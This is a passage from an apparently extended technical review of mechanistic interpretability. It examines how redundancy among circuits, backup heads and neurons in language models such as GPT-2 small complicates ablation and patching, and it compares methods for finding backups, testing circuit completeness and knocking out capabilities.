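It is less clear whether the circuits work independently inside the intact model. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first IOI circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below chance, even though the rest of the model still contained 93% of the second circuit's connections. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when everything outside it is silenced. In both cases, the model does not tolerate the loss of the first circuit. The search also favours this outcome, because it penalises any circuit whose removal leaves task performance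 intact.

### Circuits that may use a shortcut

The smallest circuit in the study is a chain of three connections. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, then to the output. With every other connection set to zero, it chooses the correct name on 86.7% of prompts.

Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the logit of the correct name in the intact model. It probably succeeds in isolation because, without the inputs that determine where it attends, it attends equally to every word so far. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would suppress "John" more, and "Mary" would get the higher score. If so, this circuit solves the task by a shortcut, not the method Wang and colleagues found, and its accuracy in isolation doesn't show that the intact model uses the shortcut.

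Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three connections is indispensable, because removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy above 99%. Removing two lowers it to about 31%. But the connections form a single chain, so removing any one already breaks it. The drop after a second removal therefore doesn't show that one connection can replace another, and it remains unexplained.

When Chen and colleagues excluded all three connections, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It did find good circuits for each of the test's two word orders separately. Each word order is easier on its own because the answer is always in the same place, the first name in one and the second in the other. A circuit can succeed by copying the name in that place, without working out which name occurs twice.

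### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also present a theorem that low-overlap circuits exist. It assumes that two sets of connections overlap little and make nearly the same contribution to the logits on every prompt, and that running the model on either set alone changes every logit by less than half the gap between the top two tokens. The top token then stays the same, so both circuits give the same answers as the full model. This conclusion is correct, but the theorem assumes the redundancy instead of proving it.

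The proof also uses a counting argument to suggest that such pairs should exist. It divides the possible effects on the logits into small boxes. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must fall in the same box, so they have nearly the same effect. If there are enough circuits per box, at least one pair in the same box must also overlap little.

This argument has two gaps. First, two circuits can have the same effect without either reproducing the model's behaviour. Second, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof counts one connection for each head and each MLP, which gives 156 in GPT-2 small and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any one size. Even with one number per prompt and two boxes per number, 156 prompts give 2¹⁵⁶ boxes. The paper's bound no longer guarantees a match at that point, although one could still occur if the connections'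 effects follow simple patterns. The case for several circuits in language models therefore depends on the experiments.

### Groups of neurons that can each change an answer

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* follows up on a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The study investigates how many neurons such a change requires and whether a different group could produce it.

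It used smaller models and questions that need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, it selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model prefer the first step's answer on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

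The study then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough to change the model's preferred answer, and sometimes one was. Of the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

Because these subsets are disjoint, a researcher could name different neurons as responsible for the same answer. This is not evidence of fault tolerance, because disturbing any one subset can change the answer. If the subsets compensated for one another, disturbing only one would leave the answer unchanged.

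Simple addition can explain much of the pattern. Suppose that the correct answer leads by 2 logits and that patching each neuron reduces the lead by 0.6. Any four neurons then change the answer, and 12 neurons contain three separate groups of four. If the lead is 4, changing the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven among the 12 must overlap. The data fit this account. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions with a lead below 4 logits, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger lead, although the study chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results. Patching several neurons together also had about 80% of the summed effect of patching them one at a time. Backups would tend to make the joint effect larger than the sum, as the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small do.

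### Removing a circuit and searching again

A more direct test for a spare circuit is to remove the first one and search the rest of the model. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this for a task about living and non-living things. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be completed with a person, such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be completed with something like "storm". They tested GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

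Punzo and colleagues used gradients to estimate the importance of each connection, then kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. This took about 2% of the connections in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models. They removed this circuit and ran the same search on the remaining connections. No circuit of any size they tried restored even 0.05% of the difference. Removing only the top 20 connections had almost the same effect, leaving at most 6% of the difference.

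This is good evidence against a compact spare circuit that the same method could find. GPT-2 small did no better than the other models, even though it was trained with 10% dropout and has backup heads for another task. But two features of the test make a backup hard to detect.

The connections outside a circuit carry activations from the opposite prompt, not zeros or averages. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, this is close to a dose of −1, which reverses the information instead of removing it. A backup that responds to a missing signal may not respond to a wrong one, and if it does, it has to outweigh the wrong signal.

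The removed circuit may also contain a bottleneck. The two prompts differ only in the verb, and the connection from the input to the first MLP was among the most important in these models. If most information about the verb passes through that connection, removing it keeps that information from all later components, including any backups. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a different objective, different data or a much larger set of connections might reveal a backup.

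### When different circuits perform the same computation

Two circuits can also look different because the search made arbitrary choices. Suppose a signal reaches a later head through two connections, either of which is enough. ACDC, a common search method, tests connections one at a time and permanently removes any whose loss changes the output very little. It therefore removes whichever of the two it tests first and keeps the other, which has become essential. Testing them in the opposite order gives a circuit with a different connection, even though the same components do the same work in both circuits. Chen and colleagues obtained substantially different IOI circuits with ACDC by changing only the order in which it visited the heads.

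In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences matter. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by outputting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They searched for a circuit three times under each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

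The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were larger. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could replace those from another. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to switch between two rules that use different components. The method found different circuits with different functions.

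Their conclusion is compatible with redundancy on a smaller scale. The search can choose between two connections only if the model still performs the behaviour when either one is removed. A single mechanism can therefore have spare connections even if no second circuit could replace the whole mechanism.

The opposite mistake is to treat several mechanisms as one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit failed completely on the box task, and the box circuit restored only 12% of the normal performance on addition. A single circuit extracted from the mixed prompts restored 92% on addition and 70% on the box task, so its high faithfulness did not reveal that it combined two mechanisms.

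Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as IOI sentences with two or three people. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. This suggests that a model can have several circuits for one task because different inputs need different processing. Having separate circuits for different inputs does not protect the model from damage, since a model that loses the circuit for three-person sentences may fail on those sentences.

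### How the method affects the answer

These studies partly disagree because they count and test circuits differently. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits share 4.1% of their connections but 64.2% of their components. Both figures need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Each circuit uses around 70% of all components, so random selections of that size would share about 54%, which makes the 64.2% overlap weak evidence of a common mechanism.

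Overlap is also a poor guide to function. Rai and colleagues tested each circuit in a pair on the other's inputs. The median overlap was 54% for pairs in which both circuits worked and 55% for pairs in which only one did.

How much the circuits overlap also depends on the standard for success. When IOI circuits had only to favour the correct name over the other, the least similar pair found shared 6% of their connections. The least similar pair shared 34% when circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible token, which fewer subnetworks can do.

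Researchers even differ on what it means to run a circuit. Some keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, while others keep only the connections that the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. This looser definition can make an incomplete circuit look sufficient and hide differences between circuits.

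The search method determines whether alternative circuits appear. Punzo and colleagues repeated their search with three samples of prompts and found circuits that overlapped by 80% to 100%. Their method ranks connections by average importance, so similar samples give similar rankings even if other circuits would also work. Chen and colleagues' search starts from random scores, and two runs on IOI shared only 18.5% of their connections, even without the penalty for overlap.

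The strictest test for fault tolerance avoids most of these choices. Researchers remove one working circuit from the full model and check whether the behaviour survives. The behaviour did not survive in the experiments by Chen and Punzo and their colleagues.

### Extra heads that speed up learning

Redundancy is clearer among single heads, and it can develop without noise in training. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer with two attention layers and no dropout. Each input showed two images with random labels, then a third image of the same kind as one of them, which the model had to label. It learned to use induction heads, which find the earlier match and copy what followed it.

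Several of the eight heads in the second layer became strong induction heads. Ablating the strongest one lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and ablating any of the others had almost no effect. Single ablations therefore made most of the heads look irrelevant. Singh and colleagues then kept one head at a time and ablated the other seven. The strongest head reached 98% accuracy alone, and so did the other heads combined. The heads' contributions add up, and the total is more than the task requires.

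To test whether the model needed the extra heads to learn the task, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, which fixes chosen activations throughout training. They trained the model once for each second-layer head, with only that head active and the same starting weights each time. Every head learned the task almost perfectly on its own, but more slowly than the full set did.

The loss function helps explain why training keeps strengthening extra heads after one can already do the task. If the correct label leads a single alternative by m logits, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). One head that provides a lead of 4 gives a loss of about 0.018, and a second head that adds another 4 reduces it to about 0.0003. Accuracy barely changes, but the loss falls more than fiftyfold, so training can strengthen both heads even if neither ever fails.

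### Votes that correct errors and votes that don't

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, found another kind of repetition in a network trained on modular addition, in this case adding numbers and giving the remainder after division by 59. Their method encourages simple, modular networks by penalising strong connections, especially between distant neurons. The trained network had three parallel modules, which they compare to a majority vote that corrects errors.

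The comparison is partly misleading because each module supplies evidence that the others lack, although the modules look like repetitions of one design. In von Neumann's threefold vote, two good copies outvote a failed one, whereas removing one module from this network cut its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how such votes combine. Each neuron responds to a wave of a particular frequency, which gives it a biased view of the answer. In an idealised version, frequency k gives each candidate answer c a score of

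cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

where a and b are the numbers to add. The correct answer scores 1, but the closest wrong answers score 0.994, so one frequency barely separates them. If the network adds all 29 distinct frequencies with equal strength, the correct answer scores 29 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. This is the same principle as the grid code, in which many ambiguous signals together identify one value.

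Whether the network can tolerate losing a frequency depends on how many it uses. If one of the 29 frequencies is missing, the correct answer still scores 28 and no wrong answer scores more than 0.5. With only a few frequencies, losing one can leave wrong answers almost level with the right one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* finds that a sufficiently wide network learns every frequency. Width can therefore separate the answers more clearly and, as a side effect, make the network tolerant of failures. It can also leave room for duplicate neurons, such as the aligned ones that develop without dropout when training starts from very small weights.

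### What the rival causes predict

If redundancy comes from spare capacity, it should increase with the network's width and decrease as the network has to learn more, even without dropout. If it is an adaptation to failures, it should depend on the dropout rate, even in networks of the same width. An experiment that varied dropout rate, width and task difficulty could separate the two causes.

If the extra heads speed up learning, they should matter most during training. A network restricted to one head should then learn more slowly but reach nearly the same final loss, provided that one head has enough capacity. If the extra heads protect against failures, the restricted network should have a higher loss while the noise continues, however long it trains. Researchers could test these predictions by repeating the clamping experiment with and without dropout.

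The explanations also differ in what the extra parts do in the intact network. Heads that develop because they raise the correct answer's score should contribute to it all the time, so ablating one should raise the loss even if accuracy stays the same. Adaptation to failures could also produce dormant backups, which contribute nothing until another part fails. If training continues without noise, weight decay should gradually remove these backups, because they add to the penalty and no longer reduce the loss, while heads that still raise the score should remain.

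If redundancy is an adaptation to failures during training, it should protect a network against about as much noise as it was trained with. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, the networks that had memorised random labels fit this prediction. For those trained on the correct labels, tolerance hardly depended on the dropout rate, which fits the spare-capacity explanation better.

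## What ablation and patching can show when components are redundant

Single ablations miss some kinds of redundancy and easily detect others. Suppose two components, A and B, produce an output that is 1 when both work and 0 when both are removed. If either component is enough to produce the full output, removing one leaves the output at 1, while removing both reduces it by 1. The interaction between A and B is the reduction from removing both minus the sum of the reductions from removing each alone. Here it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so the whole effect is an interaction and single ablations show none of it.

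If A and B each supply half of the output instead, removing either one lowers the output by 0.5 and removing both lowers it by 1. The interaction is then zero, and ablating one component at a time is enough to identify both.

Many real cases probably lie in between. Mueller describes two neurons that both drive a later component towards a plateau. If either alone brings the output to 0.8, removing one lowers the output by 0.2 and the interaction is 0.6. A careful measurement would detect the 0.2, but researchers often keep only components whose effect exceeds a cutoff, so they might discard both neurons. The two neurons may also have different functions. In another of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both help to predict the names of countries. They look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but more varied prompts would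 reveal the difference.

Testing pairs doesn't solve the problem in general, because if three components are interchangeable, removing any two still changes nothing. The number of possible sets also grows quickly with set size. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. The IOI circuit has eleven name movers and backup name movers in total, and there are about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of eleven heads.

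### Gates and the direction of patching

A pair of components works like an OR gate if either is enough for the job, and like an AND gate if both are needed. In the AND case, removing either component lowers performance by 1, removing both also lowers it by 1, and the interaction is −1. Patching in the other direction restores one component's intact output in a run where neither works. The table compares both directions for an OR gate, an AND gate, two components whose effects add up, and a component with a backup that stays inactive until the main component fails.

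| | OR gate | AND gate | Additive | A with dormant backup B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Damage from removing B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Damage from removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from restoring A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gain from restoring B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda used made-up AND and OR circuits to show that the better direction of patching depends on the gate. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) likewise recommend restoring activations for OR gates, because this finds activations that are sufficient even when redundancy makes them unnecessary.

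In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out how redundancy affects methods that search for whole circuits. Most of these methods corrupt activations and keep a connection if the output changes enough.

In an OR gate with inputs A and B, corrupting A alone changes nothing because B still works. A search that scores each connection separately gets the same result for B, so it finds neither. A greedy search such as ACDC removes A and keeps B if it tests A first.

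A greedy search that restores activations misses one input to an AND gate, just as one that ablates them misses one input to an OR gate. Restoring A changes nothing while B is still corrupted. The search leaves A restored, finds that restoring B recovers the output, and reports only B. Ablation and restoration both find components whose effects add up.

A circuit can pass one standard test while missing part of the mechanism. Suppose A and B form an AND gate, C and D form an OR gate, and the outputs of the two gates are added. The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour contains A, B and either C or D, so it omits one component of the OR gate. Destroying the behaviour with the fewest removals requires removing C, D and either A or B.

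Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore search both by corrupting connections and by restoring them. They label a connection AND if it matters only when corrupted, OR if it matters only when restored, and additive if it matters both ways. To check the labels in GPT-2 small, they removed either one or two connections into the same component. Removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, but had little effect for OR gates. For additive connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

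On IOI and two other tasks, removing circuits found by the search in both directions also damaged performance more than removing equally large circuits found by corruption alone. In the IOI circuit, almost all the connections into an OR gate came from components with the same function, as one would expect of interchangeable parts.

However, whether a connection is labelled AND, OR or additive depends partly on the method. If one patching direction is allowed to keep more connections than the other, some additive connections look like parts of AND or OR gates. Greedy search found roughly equal numbers of the three types, while searches with learned masks found far more additive connections. Components in real networks also oppose one another, which none of the three types describes.

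### Overdetermination and pre-emption

An OR gate is a case of overdetermination, like two rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. A dormant backup is closer to what philosophers call pre-emption, in which one rock breaks the bottle just before the other arrives, but the other would have broken it if the first had missed. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption.

Mueller expects ordinary ablation to find the main component, A, and miss its backup, B. This is true only if B is an imperfect backup. If B replaces the whole signal, removing either component alone changes nothing. Restoring A's activation from the intact run reveals A, but restoring B's does nothing because B was inactive in that run. A search that both removes and restores components can therefore find an OR gate but still miss a dormant backup. To find the backup, the researcher has to remove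 A before testing B.

Mueller also warns that if A causes B and B causes C, A does not necessarily cause C. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, yet the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can strongly affect a second component that strongly affects the output, yet have no total effect on the output itself. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the component does nothing inside the network. Mueller recommends also measuring a component's effect on the components that read from it.

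### Two kinds of backup in GPT-2 small

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in both directions on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The corrupted prompts used unrelated names. Restoring head 9.9, a name mover, raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting the same head lowered it by only 0.29.

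The nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern, with all nine ranking in the top 26 when corrupted but only one when restored. Restoring one of these heads alone has little effect because the rest of the circuit is still processing a prompt with no repeated name.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two results is an interaction between the head and the rest of the network. The gap is zero if their effects add, and it tends to be small if both prompts produce similar activations. The two directions' rankings of the heads had a rank correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but 0.51 when it used unrelated names. Agreement between the two directions is therefore weak evidence against redundancy when the prompts are very similar.

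The gap also doesn't show which other components are involved. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers all had a larger effect when restored than when corrupted, which suggests that they are redundant with the name movers. But ablating the name movers changed the effects of three of them by at most 0.02 each, so those three were already contributing and did not take over. Head 10.2, another documented backup, had only a small gap, but its contribution rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated. Patching alone, in either direction, would not have identified it as a backup.

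### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned this test into a method called conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a primary set S, a group of components already known to do the job. The method then scores every other component u as follows:

1. Run the intact model, run it again without u, and record how much each logit changes.
2. Run the model without S, run it again without S and u, and record the changes again.
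3. Convert each list of changes into a single number, E, that measures its size.
4. Subtract the number for the intact model from the number for the model without S.

The score is

score(u) = E(effect of u without S) − E(effect of u in the intact model)

and the size of a list of logit changes v is

E(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

averaged over the prompts and positions. Here vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is that token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by these probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift that is the same for every logit, because such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged.

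Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.8 and removing u lowers only that token's logit, by d. Then E is 0.8 × 0.2 × d², or 0.16d². A head whose d rises from 0.1 to 1 after S is removed scores about 0.158, while a head whose d stays at 1 scores zero, however important it is. The score therefore measures growth in importance. The researcher doesn't need to specify the correct answer to compute it. In GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as S, scoring the other 141 heads takes 284 evaluations of the prompt set.

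Gong and colleagues' proof that scores from the intact model can miss a dormant backup rests on a simple model:

output = base + [q + (1 − q)b]w

Here q is 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal, b is the backup's activation, and w is the signal the output depends on. Another component, n, has the same activation as the backup but doesn't appear in the formula. In the intact model, both activations are 1.

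When q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b, so removing or slightly changing b or n has no effect. Any score based only on a component's activation, gradient or single-ablation effect in the intact model must therefore be the same for b and n. When q is 0, the bracket equals b. Removing the backup, b, now eliminates w, while removing n still has no effect.

The proof assumes the backup is completely dormant in the intact model, but real backups usually show some activity there. The proof also doesn't rule out identifying b by reading the weights or by ablating several components together.

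Gong and colleagues also prove that the change in a component's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of S. If S contains three name movers, there are seven interactions: three with single heads, three with pairs and one with all three heads. The method measures their sum without estimating each one, though interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

### How well it finds the IOI backups

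In Gong and colleagues' tests, removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the two names' logits by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Conditional co-ablation ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time (a ROC-AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance). The best score from the intact model alone reached 0.665, and measuring the heads only after the removal reached 0.758, so much of the improvement comes from comparing the heads before and after the removal.

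The result depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, and the average ROC-AUC fell to 0.40.

This benchmark is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues found the backups in much the same way. Ranking heads by the growth in their direct effect gives a ROC-AUC of 0.971. Freezing heads at their outputs from the intact model provides more independent evidence. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the method's top eight heads, which lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

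They also tested whether these heads complete the circuit by removing the name movers from the full model and from an incomplete circuit, then comparing how much the margin changed in each. The difference, which they call incompleteness, was 0.47. Adding the method's top eight heads reduced it to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit.

However, adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18, even though knocking out those heads was much less like knocking out the documented backups. The measure covers the response to only one removal, so a circuit can score well without containing the right components.

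Outside this circuit, the evidence is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the score with repair measured by freezing in 12 tests of four mechanisms. The correlation was positive in 11 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

The method also needs a known primary set, which single ablations may not reveal if the backups work well. Restoring activations could provide a starting point, since it finds A both in an OR gate and in a pair with a dormant backup. The researcher could then remove A, find the components that become important, add them to S and repeat.

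### A faster search

Patching every component separately can be very expensive. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to test. Attribution patching replaces these tests with an estimate:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − normal activation) × gradient

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, provide this estimate for every component at once.

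*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two reasons why the estimate misses important components, and corrects for both. One is that when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, its gradient is near zero and is a poor guide to the effect of a large change. AtP\* avoids this by recalculating the attention weights.

The other problem occurs when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component's direct effect is 1 and later layers respond with −0.8, so the total is 0.2. If the method estimates the response as −1, the estimated total is 0 and the method misses the component. AtP\* repeats the estimate many times, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and averages the absolute values. Blocking the layer that responds keeps its response from cancelling the direct effect in the estimate.

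This helps when self-repair hides an active component, but a perfectly dormant backup has no gradient in the intact model. AtP\* reached 0.665 on the IOI backups, and the result rose to 0.938 when Gong and colleagues compared its scores with and without the name movers. Removing this primary set therefore mattered more than the choice between estimates and full ablations.

Kramár and colleagues can also calculate an upper limit on the effect of any component that AtP\* missed, by patching random subsets of the remaining components. The limit applies to each component's effect by itself, so it can be close to zero for both halves of an OR gate even though removing both would destroy the output.

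### Circuits that are stable or small

Circuits can also change when researchers change a few of the examples used to find them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running a search 1,000 times on random subsets of the examples. They include a component if it appears in nearly all the runs, exclude it if it appears in almost none, and otherwise make no decision and leave it out. With 99.9% confidence, no firm decision would change after up to r edits to the example set, where

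r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

rounded down. Here τ is the required level of agreement between runs, and p is the probability of dropping each example. If τ is 0.95 and p is 0.6, r is 1, which covers adding, removing or replacing a single example. Larger example sets allow a much larger r.

For GPT-2 small, the certified IOI circuit matched the accuracy of the ordinary one with 58% fewer connections. Anani and colleagues argue that the components left out often reflect accidental features of the examples. But components could also be left out because they are interchangeable and the search alternates between them. If it selects A in half of the runs and B in the other half, neither reaches 95% agreement, and the certified circuit contains neither. If the search always misses both, the method certifies their exclusion, because it guarantees that the result is stable but not that the circuit is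 complete.

In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) instead trains the model to use a smaller circuit. Each round ranks the connections, cuts the weakest 30%, and trains a small addition to the weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output probabilities. If accuracy drops by more than five percentage points, or the model becomes noticeably worse at predicting other text, the procedure undoes the cut and tries a smaller one. Across four tasks and eight models, the circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those from the strongest method that left the weights unchanged.

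Testing every subset of a circuit's connections is practical only when the circuit is small. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, while one with 400 has 2⁴⁰⁰. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of 19 circuits and found that 11 were exactly minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the circuit was enough. These 11 may not be unique, because the tests didn't include connections outside each circuit.

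The disadvantage of condensation is that the resulting circuit belongs to the altered model. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original models on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and nearly all their connections also belonged to the larger circuits found in the original models. Neither result shows that the computation stayed the same. The condensed IOI circuit in GPT-2 small kept all three name movers but lost three of the eight backups. Senthil Kumar suggests that rankings made in the intact model may undervalue backups. Condensation may therefore remove the redundancy that a researcher wants to study.

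### Which claims each intervention supports

Redundancy affects claims about necessity, sufficiency, completeness and uniqueness in different ways.

| Claim about a component or circuit | Intervention that supports it | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Removing it from the intact model damages the behaviour | If there is no damage, it may still be in use, with another component covering for it |
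| Sufficient | Restoring it brings the behaviour back, or the behaviour survives when everything else is gone | The intact model may use other routes as well |
| Complete | The circuit and the full model respond alike to the same removals, including joint ones | An untested combination may expose a missing component |
| Unique | An exhaustive search finds no other circuit that can do the job | In a large model the search is impossible, although one working alternative is enough to disprove the claim |

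All four claims also depend on the prompts and on the dose that the replacement values deliver.

### Knocking out a capability

To eliminate a capability, a researcher needs a set of components whose removal stops the behaviour. This set can differ from the smallest circuit that explains the behaviour. It must include every input to an OR gate, but needs only one input to an AND gate. Removing a faithful circuit may not stop the behaviour, because the circuit may include only one of an OR gate's inputs.

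Ablation is most efficient when it targets a bottleneck that every route depends on, like the one Punzo and colleagues may have removed. After any ablation, the researcher should search the model again, because components that looked irrelevant before may now produce the behaviour.

Ablating more components doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help while the circuit is intact, and ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. A very low logit difference can therefore be misleading, because a model that consistently prefers the wrong name can still tell the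 two names apart.

Further training may also reverse a knockout. Senthil Kumar found that training could make as few as three connections carry a behaviour that normally uses many more. The connections had to be carefully selected, and random sets of the same size never matched their accuracy. Whether training could restore a capability after a knockout would depend on which connections remained.
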